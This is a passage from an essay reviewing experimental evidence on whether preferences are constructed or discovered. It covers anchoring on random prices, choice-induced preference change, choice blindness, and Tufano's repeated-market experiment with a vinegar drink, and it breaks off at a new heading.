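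In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the main noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than people who had considered 10, compared with 50% more in the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71), compared with about 0.94 in the original. The data from the original experiment are lost, which limits how closely anyone can compare the two.

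Maniadis and colleagues also argued that a single surprising result deserves less trust than its p-value suggests. Let π be the share of ideas in a field that are true, 1 − β the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α the chance that it reports a false one. The probability that a statistically significant finding is true is then:

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

If one idea in ten is true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive finding has a 64% chance of being true. That chance falls to 33% if five teams test the idea independently and at least one of them gets a positive result. Replication raises it quickly. With ten teams, the calculated chance rises from 22% after the first positive result to 91% after two successful replications.

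Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), on their blog Data Colada, that the Bologna results were too imprecise to distinguish a zero effect from a sizable one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down. Lengthening the noise from 10 to 60 seconds also raised prices less in Bologna, by 84% against 134% in the original study. Relative to the effect of length, anchoring was about as strong in both studies, as Maniadis and colleagues had noted. Simonsohn and colleagues also examined the original paper's p-values. Selective reporting tends to produce values just under .05, but four of the original five were below .01 and the other was below .02.

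This reply answers the Bologna study better than it answers the UCLA ones, which tested different goods and found almost nothing. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested whether differences in procedure might explain the conflict. Their 116 students either used their Social Security digits or drew a numbered card, and took part either in class or in a laboratory. On average, an extra dollar in the number raised the price people offered by 19 cents. Neither the source of the number nor the setting made a detectable difference, although with so few people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. In a second experiment, with 82 students, anchoring occurred whether the researchers introduced the task as a class exercise or as an experiment.

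In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) made it obvious to participants that the first price they considered was random. In their preregistered study, 316 people in Amsterdam each rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents.

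The table compares the experiments, mostly using calculations by Ioannidis and colleagues.

| Study | What people priced | Source of the number | People | How much higher prices were with a high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Wine, chocolates and other goods | Social Security number | 55 | 71% |
| Ariely and colleagues | Unpleasant noise | Experimenter | 132 | 50% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Goods, selling prices | Computer | About 79 in each of two experiments | 0% |
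| Fudenberg and colleagues | Goods, buying prices | Computer | 78 | −1% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Lotteries | Computer | 108 | −4% |
| Maniadis and colleagues | Unpleasant noise | Experimenter | 116 | 29% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Dinners, headphones and other goods | Social Security number or cards | 117 on average across three experiments | 30% |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | Dice | 316 | 5% |

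Ioannidis and colleagues combined these results with others in a small meta-analysis of experiments that used real payments. Anchoring was substantial when people could have thought the number was informative, and close to zero when the experimenters made clear that it was not. They put Social Security numbers in the first group because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment had thought theirs was informative. On this view, people mistake the number for useful information, much as a patient might take a doctor's wording of a survival rate as a recommendation.

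The meta-analysis doesn't entirely settle the matter. The evidence of no effect comes from only two research teams, the one at UCLA and the one that wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis classes the numbered cards as possibly informative, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the numbers and the real price. It also classes the poetry experiments as informative, although students in the last one could see that their own final digit had determined which question they were asked.

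Later experiments still find that anchoring has a moderate effect on what people offer for ordinary goods, when they aren't told plainly that the number is meaningless. In most of these experiments, people shown high numbers offered 20% to 50% more than people shown low ones, and the typical effect was around 0.6 standard deviations. When the number is openly random, the difference is about 5% or less. Anchoring tends to be somewhat stronger for unfamiliar experiences such as noises and nasty drinks, but the estimates vary widely. Yoon and colleagues found that the effect also depends on whether the numbers fall within the range people would consider paying. This fits the idea that people begin with a range, and it means that they have some limits before anyone shows them a number.

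### How long an anchored price lasts

All of these studies measured prices within minutes or hours of the first number. Yoon and Fong's *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019) measured them again weeks later. In the first experiment, 150 students completed three sessions. They considered buying six goods at a random price and named the most they would pay for each. They named their prices again either four or eight weeks later, and half of them also did so after one week.

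At first, each extra dollar in the random number raised the students' offers by about 24 cents. The effect shrank sharply in the first week, then levelled off, and was still 14 cents after eight weeks. So a student who had drawn 80 would initially have offered about $14 more than one who had drawn 20, and about $8 more eight weeks later.

The students might have remembered their first offers and repeated them to seem consistent. In a second experiment, with 628 people online, Yoon and Fong had half the participants consider the random prices, then wait a week before naming any of their own. After the wait, the random prices affected their offers as much as they affected the offers of people who had named a price immediately. All the participants had said yes or no to the random price before making an offer, but those whose offers contradicted their answers showed, if anything, more anchoring.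 Memory of the number didn't seem to explain the effect either. In the first experiment, only 41 students could recall their number, and the researchers found no sign that anchoring had lasted better among them.

A third experiment compared people who had considered a random price with people who had not. Over the following week, offers changed less among people who had considered a low or middling price than among people who had considered none. High prices had a less lasting effect, and a week later the people who had considered them offered about the same on average as those who had considered none.

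These experiments show that an accident during valuation can still have an effect two months later, but they don't show exactly what lasts. Ioannidis and colleagues include this work, too, among the studies in which people might have thought the number was informative. A student who took $80 as a hint about what humidifiers cost could remember them as expensive long after forgetting the number. The student would then have a lasting belief about prices, but might not want a humidifier any more than before.

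### Re-rating features until one option wins

People also work out how much they care about each feature of the options, and the evidence leans more towards these judgments fading. The psychologist Dan Simon and his colleagues explain them by constraint satisfaction, a process in which a person adjusts many connected judgments until they fit together. In most theories of choice, judgments about the features shape the decision, but in constraint satisfaction the emerging decision also changes those judgments. As a person comes to favour one option, its good points seem more important and those of its rival less so.

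Suppose a boot buyer rates four features out of ten. Leather has dryness (6) and durability (5) on its side, a total of 11, and mesh has lightness (6) and low price (4), a total of 10. Now let each of leather's features gain half the size of its lead, and each of mesh's features lose the same amount:

| | Dryness | Durability | Lightness | Low price | Leather's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
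| After one round | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| After two rounds | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The rule is invented, but it shows how a near tie can become an easy decision without any new facts. By the end, the buyer can sincerely say that he has never cared much about weight, though he might have said the same about dryness if mesh had started one point ahead.

The experiment in *The Elasticity of Preferences* fits this account. Six to eight weeks after the first decision, people's ratings of the features had returned to near their original levels, and they then shifted to support the next choice. People who switched options came to favour the features they had marked down the first time. If the first decision had permanently changed what people cared about, their ratings should have stayed at the new levels until the second decision and then moved further in the same direction.

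The difference between ratings and prices is partly one of degree. The random number also lost nearly half of its influence on prices within two months, and ratings that returned "near" their original levels may have kept a little of the change. But the re-rating helped people choose between closely matched options, and once they had chosen, they no longer needed the exaggerated ratings.

### Why consistent choices do not show a prior want

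The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people choosing at random would still buy less of something, on average, when its price rises. Someone with £20 who buys a random number of £1 coffees, anywhere from none to 20, will buy ten on average. If the price rises to £2, they can afford at most ten and will buy five on average. Their purchases fall because of their budget, even though they have no preference about how much coffee to drink. A shopkeeper who sees customers buy less coffee when the price rises therefore can't conclude from this alone that they know what coffee is worth to them.

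People can also make themselves consistent. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered every earlier choice and insisted on transitivity would never violate it, whatever had determined the first choice. One person's purchases may therefore look consistent without showing whether the person had a preference at the start. The noise experiments revealed the arbitrary influence on people's first choices only because the researchers had given different people different numbers.

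A preference that served only a single decision should weaken once the decision is over, and change direction if the person later chooses something else. A lasting preference should return after a delay without a reminder. To test whether it also existed before the first choice, researchers can vary the starting point and see whether people end up with the same preference. By that test, the MBA students already preferred the better wine to the ordinary one, because nearly all of them ranked the two the same way whatever their digits. Their dollar prices did not pass the test, because they varied with the digits.

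Asking about the same thing in another form also helps. In one of the noise experiments, 90 students set prices that depended on their Social Security numbers. Those with high numbers averaged $5.76, and the others averaged $3.55. The students then ranked the noise by annoyance among events such as missing a bus, having a blood test and buying spoiled milk. The numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have had a fair idea of how unpleasant the noise was and been unsure only of how many dollars that was worth.

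A system trained on the first offers made by Yoon and Fong's students could have predicted their offers two months later fairly well, but its predictions would have partly reflected the number each student had drawn.

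## How the act of choosing changes what people like

An accidental number can influence what people will pay for something two months later, and choosing may also have a lasting influence. Someone who hesitates between two pairs of boots and picks the leather ones may like leather a little more from then on, just because they picked it. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. If this happens, it supports the first premise of the delegation argument better than Hoeffler and Ariely's noise experiments could, because each choice would help settle the preference behind it.

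### Brehm's experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several household goods, let them choose between two they had rated about equally, and then had them rate the goods again. Their ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives and measure it by adding the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected one's.

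Researchers repeated the experiment for half a century with art prints, jobs and smells, and with patients who had amnesia. Most explained the results with cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to Festinger, a close choice makes people uncomfortable because the rejected option has good points and the chosen one has bad points. They relieve the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected.

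### How noisy ratings can look like a change of taste

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's method would find a spread even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a student's liking for a Monet print stays at 8 out of 10 and her liking for a Van Gogh print stays at 6, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A quarter of the time she will rate both prints 7, and an experimenter looking for a close choice will pair them. She then chooses the Monet because she likes it better. When she rates the prints again, the Monet will get 8 on average and the Van Gogh 6, so choosing seems to have raised her liking for one by a point and lowered it for the other by a point.

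People do not always choose the thing they like better. If d is the true difference in liking between two items with the same first rating, and q is the chance that the person chooses the one they like more, the false spread will average:

d(2q − 1)

With d = 2, the spread is 2 if the student always chooses the Monet, 1.2 if she chooses it 80% of the time, and zero if she chooses by tossing a coin. Equal ratings often hide such a difference, since brain activity can predict which of two equally rated holidays people will choose.

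Chen and Risen proved the general result from three mild assumptions: that ratings reflect people's liking, that they do so imperfectly, and that choices at least partly reflect liking. They also found a fault in the usual comparison with people who rated twice and never chose. Typically, about a quarter of choosers go against their first ratings, and researchers excluded them. But researchers could not exclude the same kind of people from the comparison group, because nobody knew what its members would have chosen.

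Chen and Risen measured the false spread by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all 15 again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice, so the choice could not have influenced either ranking. Even so, the print they later chose gained 1.75 places on the other one between the two rankings. In the group that chose before ranking again, the chosen print gained 2.20 places, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Analyzing the same data the traditional way, by dropping the choosers who went against their first ranking, would have shown a significant effect of choosing (p = .046).

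These students made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would get whichever print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for people who chose after the first ranking but before the second, and 0.94 for those who chose after both (p = .06). Roughly half of the apparent change therefore occurred even when people had not yet chosen.

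Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated Brehm's experiment with people whose tastes never changed. The simulated ratings still spread further apart after close choices than after easy ones. A close choice reveals a difference that the ratings had missed, whereas choosing an item rated 9 over one rated 3 reveals very little. Dissonance theory also predicts this pattern, for a different reason, and researchers had long treated the pattern as evidence for the theory.

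### How much of the effect is real

Izuma and Murayama combined four results from experiments that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of experiments that had mostly not dealt with it found an effect of 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people in total and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). They saw no sign that researchers had published only their successes. The studies were small, averaging about 51 people each, but together they make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from noise.

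In a correction that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published in 2012, people choose between each of the two equally rated items and some other item, rather than choosing between the two directly. One is paired with something the person rated higher and usually loses, while the other is paired with something rated lower and usually wins. Izuma and Murayama point out that the researchers introduced a bias by dropping the cases in which a choice went the unexpected way, because the remaining choices still reveal something about what people like. When Alós-Ferrer's group put those cases back in, which removes the bias, they still found a change in liking.

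Another kind of evidence comes from comparing how well people's ratings before and after choosing predict their choices. If the spread were only noise around a fixed liking, both sets of ratings should predict the choices equally well. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, report that in their earlier analysis of several experiments, the second ratings were more closely related to the choices than the first, as one would expect if choosing had changed people's liking. But people might also get better at using a rating scale with practice, in which case their second ratings would more accurately reflect a taste that had not changed.

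### Choices that people wrongly believed were theirs

The formula above implies that the false spread disappears when the choice has nothing to do with liking. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) arranged this in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* by deceiving people about what they were choosing between. Twenty-one people looked at the names of 80 holiday destinations, imagined spending their next holiday in each, and rated how happy they would be there from 1 to 6. The experimenter then told them the study was about subliminal decisions and, to convince them, showed them an article on the subject from the same laboratory.

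People pressed a left or right button to choose between two destinations that they believed had flashed on the screen for two milliseconds, too briefly to notice. In fact, only strings of symbols had flashed. After each press, the screen showed two names, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one on the side they had picked. In about three-quarters of the trials, the computer had paired destinations that the person had rated the same.

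When people rated the destinations again, they raised their ratings of those they thought they had chosen (p < .03), but only slightly, by about a tenth of a point at most. Their ratings of the others did not change.

Sharot and her colleagues then tested what happens when a computer chooses. Nineteen people saw pairs of destinations, with a star beside the one the computer had picked for their next holiday. They pressed a button to show which it was, so that they would pay attention and make the same movements as people in the first experiment. Their ratings did not change detectably for either destination. A third experiment, with 20 people, added the strings of symbols, in case these had reminded people of censored swear words and made the blind choices more emotional. Again, the computer's choices had no detectable effect.

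These results suggest that people come to like an option better only if they think they chose it themselves, which matters for anyone who lets a machine choose. But the evidence is thin. All the choices were hypothetical, and each group had only about 20 people. Even in the blind-choice group, the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations did not change by significantly different amounts (p < .1). A clear result in one small group and an unclear one in another may differ only by chance. Sharot and colleagues compared the groups directly and found that being chosen raised a destination's rating more when people thought the choice was theirs (p < .01). But their analysis seems to have treated two scores from each of the 60 people as independent, and it used the best-fitting of several models. Both can make a result look more certain than it is.

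Studies of children and monkeys have had similar problems. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time. When the experimenter instead handed them one of the first two stickers, they later took the other one 53% of the time. Capuchin monkeys choosing between coloured sweets behaved similarly.

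Chen and Risen replied that 37% is about what one should expect from children whose tastes never changed. If a child prefers sticker A to sticker B, the child's ranking of A, B and a third sticker, C, must be ABC, ACB or CAB. B beats C only in the first, so if the three rankings are equally likely, the child should take B over C about a third of the time.

Egan's group tried again in 2010, with children who chose without seeing the objects and monkeys that only seemed to choose. This solved the original problem, but Izuma and Murayama found the new results hard to interpret. The group tested the children's liking with another blind choice, which cannot show what a child likes. They tested the monkeys with ten ordinary choices in a row, any of which might have changed what the monkeys liked again.

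### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used a card trick to give people photographs they had rejected. Forty people, most of them students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces for four seconds each and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph over to them and asked why they had picked it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

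People noticed only 11% of the swaps straight away and another 9% when they later rated the two faces. In a further 13% of cases, they said at the end that something had seemed odd. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made. Johansson's group calls this behaviour choice blindness and has also found it with jam, tea and voting intentions.

Later in the session, people chose between the same pairs again, without any swaps. They picked the face they had originally chosen 93% of the time if the experimenter had not swapped the faces the first time, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, they picked their original choice just 44% of the time, and so chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. At the end they rated all the faces one at a time, and gave the faces they had first rejected an average of 5.2 out of 10 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise.

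People with a weak preference may be less likely to notice that they have the wrong card, which could bias the comparison between noticed and unnoticed swaps. Comparing all swapped pairs with unswapped pairs avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap. This comparison shows that the swap changed later choices, but not exactly how. People had held the photograph and thought of reasons for liking it, and finding those reasons might have made them like it more whether or not they believed they had chosen it.

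### Whether the change lasts

Most of these experiments ended within an hour or so, but Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) followed people for much longer in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*. Nineteen people rated the holiday destinations, chose between pairs with the names in full view, and rated them again a few minutes later. Nine of them rated the destinations again about three years afterwards. When they had chosen between two destinations they had rated equally, they still rated the one they picked more highly than they had at the start (p < .025).

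A computer chose for a comparison group of 20 people, nine of whom came back two and a half years later to rate the destinations again. About six months after that, they made their own choices between the pairs. The researchers used those late choices to estimate how much spread existing preferences would produce. Soon after the original choices, the rise in the first group was larger than this estimate (p < .025). As Izuma and Murayama note, the report includes no such comparison for the ratings made years later. Choices made after three years may also be a poor guide to what people liked at the beginning, in which case the estimate would be too low. With nine people in each group, the study gives some reason to think that the change can last, but it can't show how often it does.

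Nobody in the experiment won a holiday, but Sharot's group cite a 1971 study by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci that followed business school graduates into the jobs they chose. The graduates' extra liking for the chosen job faded once they had started work, while their lower opinion of the jobs they had turned down persisted. Choosing may have its most lasting effect on how people see the options they never try.

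### Why paid lotteries gave a different result

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect with real money and without deception. They offered people eight target lotteries, one of which paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some people first saw each target beside a plainly worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one. Others first saw it beside a plainly better lottery, such as one with a 37% chance of the larger prize. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so the researchers could randomly assign who chose it and who rejected it.

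Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. For the target above, the new lottery offered a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. The researchers paid out on one of each person's 16 choices. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the targets earlier should have chosen them more often in this round.

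People who had chosen the targets earlier took them about as often as people who had rejected them, averaging 6.05 and 6.02 times out of 8. A separate group, who had never seen the targets before, averaged 6.06. The researchers had said in advance that they would leave out anyone who ever picked a plainly worse lottery, which left 586 people.

The experiment was much larger than the blind-choice study, but it had two weaknesses. Alós-Ferrer and Granic ended up with slightly fewer than the 650 people they wanted for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. And in four of the eight pairs, at least 86% of people took the target whether they had chosen or rejected it earlier, which left little room for an increase. In the other four pairs, people who had chosen the targets earlier took them about 60% of the time, compared with about 58% for people who had rejected them,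 a difference well within the range of chance.

Choosing seems to affect what people do later as well as what they say on a rating scale. Johansson found that people who didn't notice a swap went on to choose differently. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) also supports this, with a reanalysis of snack choices that Bakkour's group had recorded in a brain scanner. Thirty people first said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3. They then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, knowing that they were choosing what to eat at the end.

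People who saw the same pair of snacks twice were more likely to repeat their choice if the second time came soon after the first. One rule predicted their choices better than the prices they had named. After each choice, it raised the chosen snack's value by a fixed amount and lowered the rejected snack's value by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. The rule also worked better when the researchers applied it to the choices in their true order than in reverse, which should not happen if the choices merely revealed fixed values. The order also mattered in a second dataset, but it made no clear difference in a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

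The table compares the experiments on the features that might explain the different results.

| Experiment | Options | Real outcome | How researchers measured the change | Shift towards the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, second experiment | Art prints | Yes | Rankings | Uncertain (p = .06) |
| Sharot and colleagues, blind choice | Holiday destinations | No | Ratings | Yes |
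| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | No | Choices and ratings | Yes |
| Zylberberg and colleagues | Snacks | Yes | Choices | Yes |
| Alós-Ferrer and Granic | Lotteries | Yes | Choices | No |

The snack experiment also had real outcomes and used choices, so neither sets the lotteries apart. One difference is that people knew everything about the lotteries. A 32% chance of £4.70 leaves nothing to imagine, but someone considering Greece has to imagine the weather, the food and the company, and may imagine them as nicer after choosing it. Still, a full description does not guarantee a settled preference. The gamblers who put a higher price on the long shot had chosen the safe bet, even though both bets were fully described.

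The other difference is that the first choice between lotteries was obvious. Someone who takes a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance of the same prize gives up nothing and learns nothing about their own tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that people may have to make a trade-off before a choice can change what they like, and say that nobody had yet found a good way to test this with economic decisions. Their result is evidence against the idea that picking something automatically makes it more attractive, but it tells us much less about hard choices.

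### Three explanations of the change

Dissonance theory can explain the blind-choice results. Someone who rates Greece and Thailand equally and then commits to Greece has acted in a way that doesn't fit the rating, and can remove the conflict by deciding that Greece is better. When a computer picks Greece, the person has no such conflict to remove.

Recent work has made dissonance theory look less secure. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, led a project in which many laboratories repeated another of the theory's classic experiments. People write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who feel they wrote it freely will move towards the essay's view. The results cast doubt on whether the experiment gives robust evidence of dissonance. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*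 reanalysed the data using people's own reports of how free they had felt, and found that these did make a difference. However, those feelings were not assigned at random, so people who felt free may have differed in other ways. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, says that the project tested only one type of experiment and could not refute the theory. The project also did not test Brehm's design, so it weakens one explanation of choice-induced change but does not show that the change is unreal.

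The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation, self-perception theory, in 1967. According to Bem, people often work out their own tastes as they would a stranger's, by looking at behaviour. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who can't remember whether she likes a shampoo but does remember buying it. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry at the time or that the shampoo was on offer, so she concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again.

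Self-perception fits the blind-choice experiment particularly well. People had just been told that their button presses expressed a preference between names they could not consciously see. If they believed this, it made sense to rate the destinations they had picked more highly, because their picks looked like new evidence of their own taste. A computer's random pick offers no such evidence. On this reading, the experiment changed how happy people expected to be in Greece, but may not have changed how much they would enjoy it. The people who missed the card swap also had false evidence of what they liked.

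In both dissonance and self-perception theory, preferences change after the choice. Lee and Pezzulo argue that they can change earlier, while people are still deciding. Suppose someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, thinking mostly about taste. Taste doesn't help them choose, so they start to think about health and take the orange. They are still thinking about health when they rate the snacks again, so they rate the orange higher. In simulations using ratings from 457 people, Lee and Pezzulo showed that such a process can produce the main patterns researchers have found in the spread, without any discomfort afterwards. They also report earlier evidence that the spread is largest during deliberation and has partly faded by the next rating, much as people's exaggerated ratings of features fade after a decision.

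In ordinary choices, where people compare the options first, deliberation could account for much of the change in what they like. It cannot explain the blind choices, because people had no features to compare until after they pressed the button. It can't easily explain the card trick either, because people had deliberated and chosen the other face.

The snack data also allow for the possibility that choosing changes nothing. A person who fancies something salty will pick crisps now and pick them again a few minutes later, then lose interest as the craving passes. The first choice reflects the craving and doesn't cause it. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which people's thoughts about a snack carry over from one choice to the next, and it reproduced the main results, but they can't tell whether the snack's value to the person changed during the decision or after it.

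### Repeating a choice until it becomes a taste

One choice has a small effect, but people buy coffee or beer hundreds of times. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, worked out what would happen if every choice pulled a person's taste a little way towards the chosen option. Their model describes each option by its features. It also gives the person an ideal point, the combination of features they would like best. The appeal of an option depends on how close it is to that ideal:

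a(o) = −γ √[Σ wⱼ(oⱼ − pⱼ)²]

Here oⱼ is the option's score on feature j, pⱼ is the person's ideal score, wⱼ is how much attention they give the feature, and γ controls how strongly distance affects their choices. After each choice, the person's ideal moves towards the option they took, and they give more attention to the features that distinguished that option from the one they rejected.

Hornsby and Love simulated someone choosing between two kinds of beer that tasted alike but had labels of different colours. At the start, the person's ideal was equally far from both. After 10,000 choices, the person strongly preferred one of them. The first few choices, which were more or less random, had determined which one. As with the students' arbitrary first prices, an accident at the start led to orderly behaviour later.

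The model also predicts that people will come to like anything that resembles the option they chose, and Hornsby and Love tested this in two experiments. In one, people designed a toy robot and then saw that it had an unfamiliar pattern on its back. Afterwards they tended to prefer that pattern to others. In the other, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were then more likely to agree with an opinion their candidate later revealed on a subject such as abortion, whether the opinion was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. This suggests that a choice made for a poor reason can influence views on things the person was not thinking about when they chose. It does not show that people adjusted their opinions to be consistent, because they might simply have trusted a candidate they already felt friendly towards.

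For evidence from everyday life, Hornsby and Love cite a study by Peter Riefer, Love and colleagues of 283,000 British shoppers. The more times in a row shoppers had bought the same product, the more likely they were to buy it again. The model predicts this, but Chen and Risen's warning applies here too. Suppose half of all shoppers are loyal and repeat their last purchase 90% of the time, while the other half repeat it 50% of the time, and these rates never change. Across all shoppers, the chance of a repeat is 70%. Among those who have just repeated once it is 76%, and among those who have repeated three times in a row it is 84%, because loyal shoppers make up a larger share of those with longer runs.

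An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving randomly selected shoppers a discount on one brand of coffee for a month and seeing whether they kept buying it at full price. But the shoppers would also have drunk the coffee, and might keep buying it because they had found out that they liked it.

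## How people find out their tastes by trying things

Shoppers may keep buying a coffee after a month-long discount because they have found out that they like it. If so, they already had a taste for it before their first cup and discovered it by drinking the coffee.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, turned this idea into a general theory in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent and stable preferences but don't automatically know them. As Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, biases can influence people when a task is new to them, but with enough at stake and enough experience, they make choices that reflect what they wanted all along. On this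 view, the gamblers in Las Vegas contradicted themselves because the task was new to them.

Practice can teach people how a task works as well as what they like. Someone who has sold a few things at auction may learn that asking for more than an item is worth to them doesn't benefit them, without learning anything about their own tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) distinguish these two kinds of learning in *Preference Discovery*, and only learning about one's tastes is discovery in Plott's sense. When people contradict themselves less after practice, either kind of learning could be the cause.

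Kahneman objected in 1996 that Plott treated rational choices as if they needed no explanation and used psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this to explaining visual illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance. This error shows that blur is one of the cues they use to judge distance, even when they judge it correctly. Similarly, the processes that produce preference reversals might also produce stable preferences, so a preference that settles after practice may not have existed at the start.

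### Discovery, acquired taste and habit

Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, try to separate the reasons why doing something can make people want to do it again. The simplest is discovery, as when a person who expects to dislike raw fish tries sushi and finds the first bite delicious. Discovery can take longer when the person needs a skill first. Skiing frightens most beginners, but after lessons they may find that they enjoy it.

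Experience changes the taste itself when people acquire a taste. Chapman and Gneezy describe three ways this can happen. People tend to grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. With experience, they also stop minding unpleasant features, such as the bitterness of coffee. And they can come to enjoy a flavour because something pleasant has regularly followed it, as the lift from caffeine follows coffee.

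Other people keep drinking coffee for the caffeine but never come to like the taste. Chapman and Gneezy suggest imagining a magic button that delivers the result of an activity without the activity itself. Someone who would press the button and skip the coffee has learned a new way to get something they already wanted, while a person who loves the taste would happily drink a good decaf alone.

Habits need not involve liking. Psychologists define a habit as a response that a familiar situation triggers, as when a student who always cycles home after class does so on an evening when she has arranged to eat out. Economists call an activity a habit when doing it once makes it easier to do again. A regular swimmer knows where to park and when the pool is quiet, so each visit takes less effort than the first.

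The coffee buyers' behaviour fits all of these explanations, but other observations could help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What the month of cheap coffee did | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Revealed a liking that already existed | They enjoy it from the first few cups |
| Acquired taste | Created a liking | They enjoy it more as the weeks pass |
| Learning what it does | Taught them that it wakes them up | They would take the caffeine without the coffee |
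| Habit | Made buying it automatic or easier | They buy less when their routine changes |

Discovering a taste and acquiring one are the hardest pair to tell apart. Someone who starts to like a brand after drinking it for weeks may have acquired the taste, or may have had a fixed liking for it that took weeks to find out because the first few cups were badly made. Chapman and Gneezy leave open whether tastes change only in people who want them to. A child whose parents pay them for every mouthful of spinach might eat it for a month and still dislike it as much as before.

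### Bidding to drink vinegar

If trying things only reveals tastes people already have, they should end up valuing a thing the same way whatever happens along the way. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this with 200 students at the University of East Anglia and a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. Everyone first drank 30 ml of it. Then, in groups of five or seven, they said how much money they would need to drink another 60 ml. The middle bid in each group became the price, and everyone who had bid less drank the mixture and was paid that price. Each group did this six times.

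Tufano assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' average bids should have been similar at the start. If the six rounds only helped people find their fixed values, the averages should also have been similar at the end. Even a shared mistake, such as asking for too much at first, would have faded in every group.

In the first round, differences between groups made up 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce in groups of that size. By the sixth round they made up 57%. Within each group, meanwhile, the bids had moved closer together. This is what would happen if people adjusted their bids towards the last price they had seen:

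new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.3, and a student starts by asking for £1.50. After five adjustments, the student asks for £1.08 if the group's price stays at £1, or £1.92 if it stays at £2.

Tufano had also tried to influence the opening bids by first asking people about a payment of 5p, 25p or £1.25. Unlike the amounts in the original noise experiments, these had no significant effect, so the gaps that grew between the groups' bids began as small chance differences.

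The students had tasted the drink, so they had little reason to treat other people's bids as information about how nasty it was. But like the students who priced annoying noises, they had no going rate to refer to. Tufano's results are therefore compatible with a fixed dislike of the drink, but they count against the idea that repeated trading reveals a fixed price for putting up with it.

### Feedback and the taste for risk

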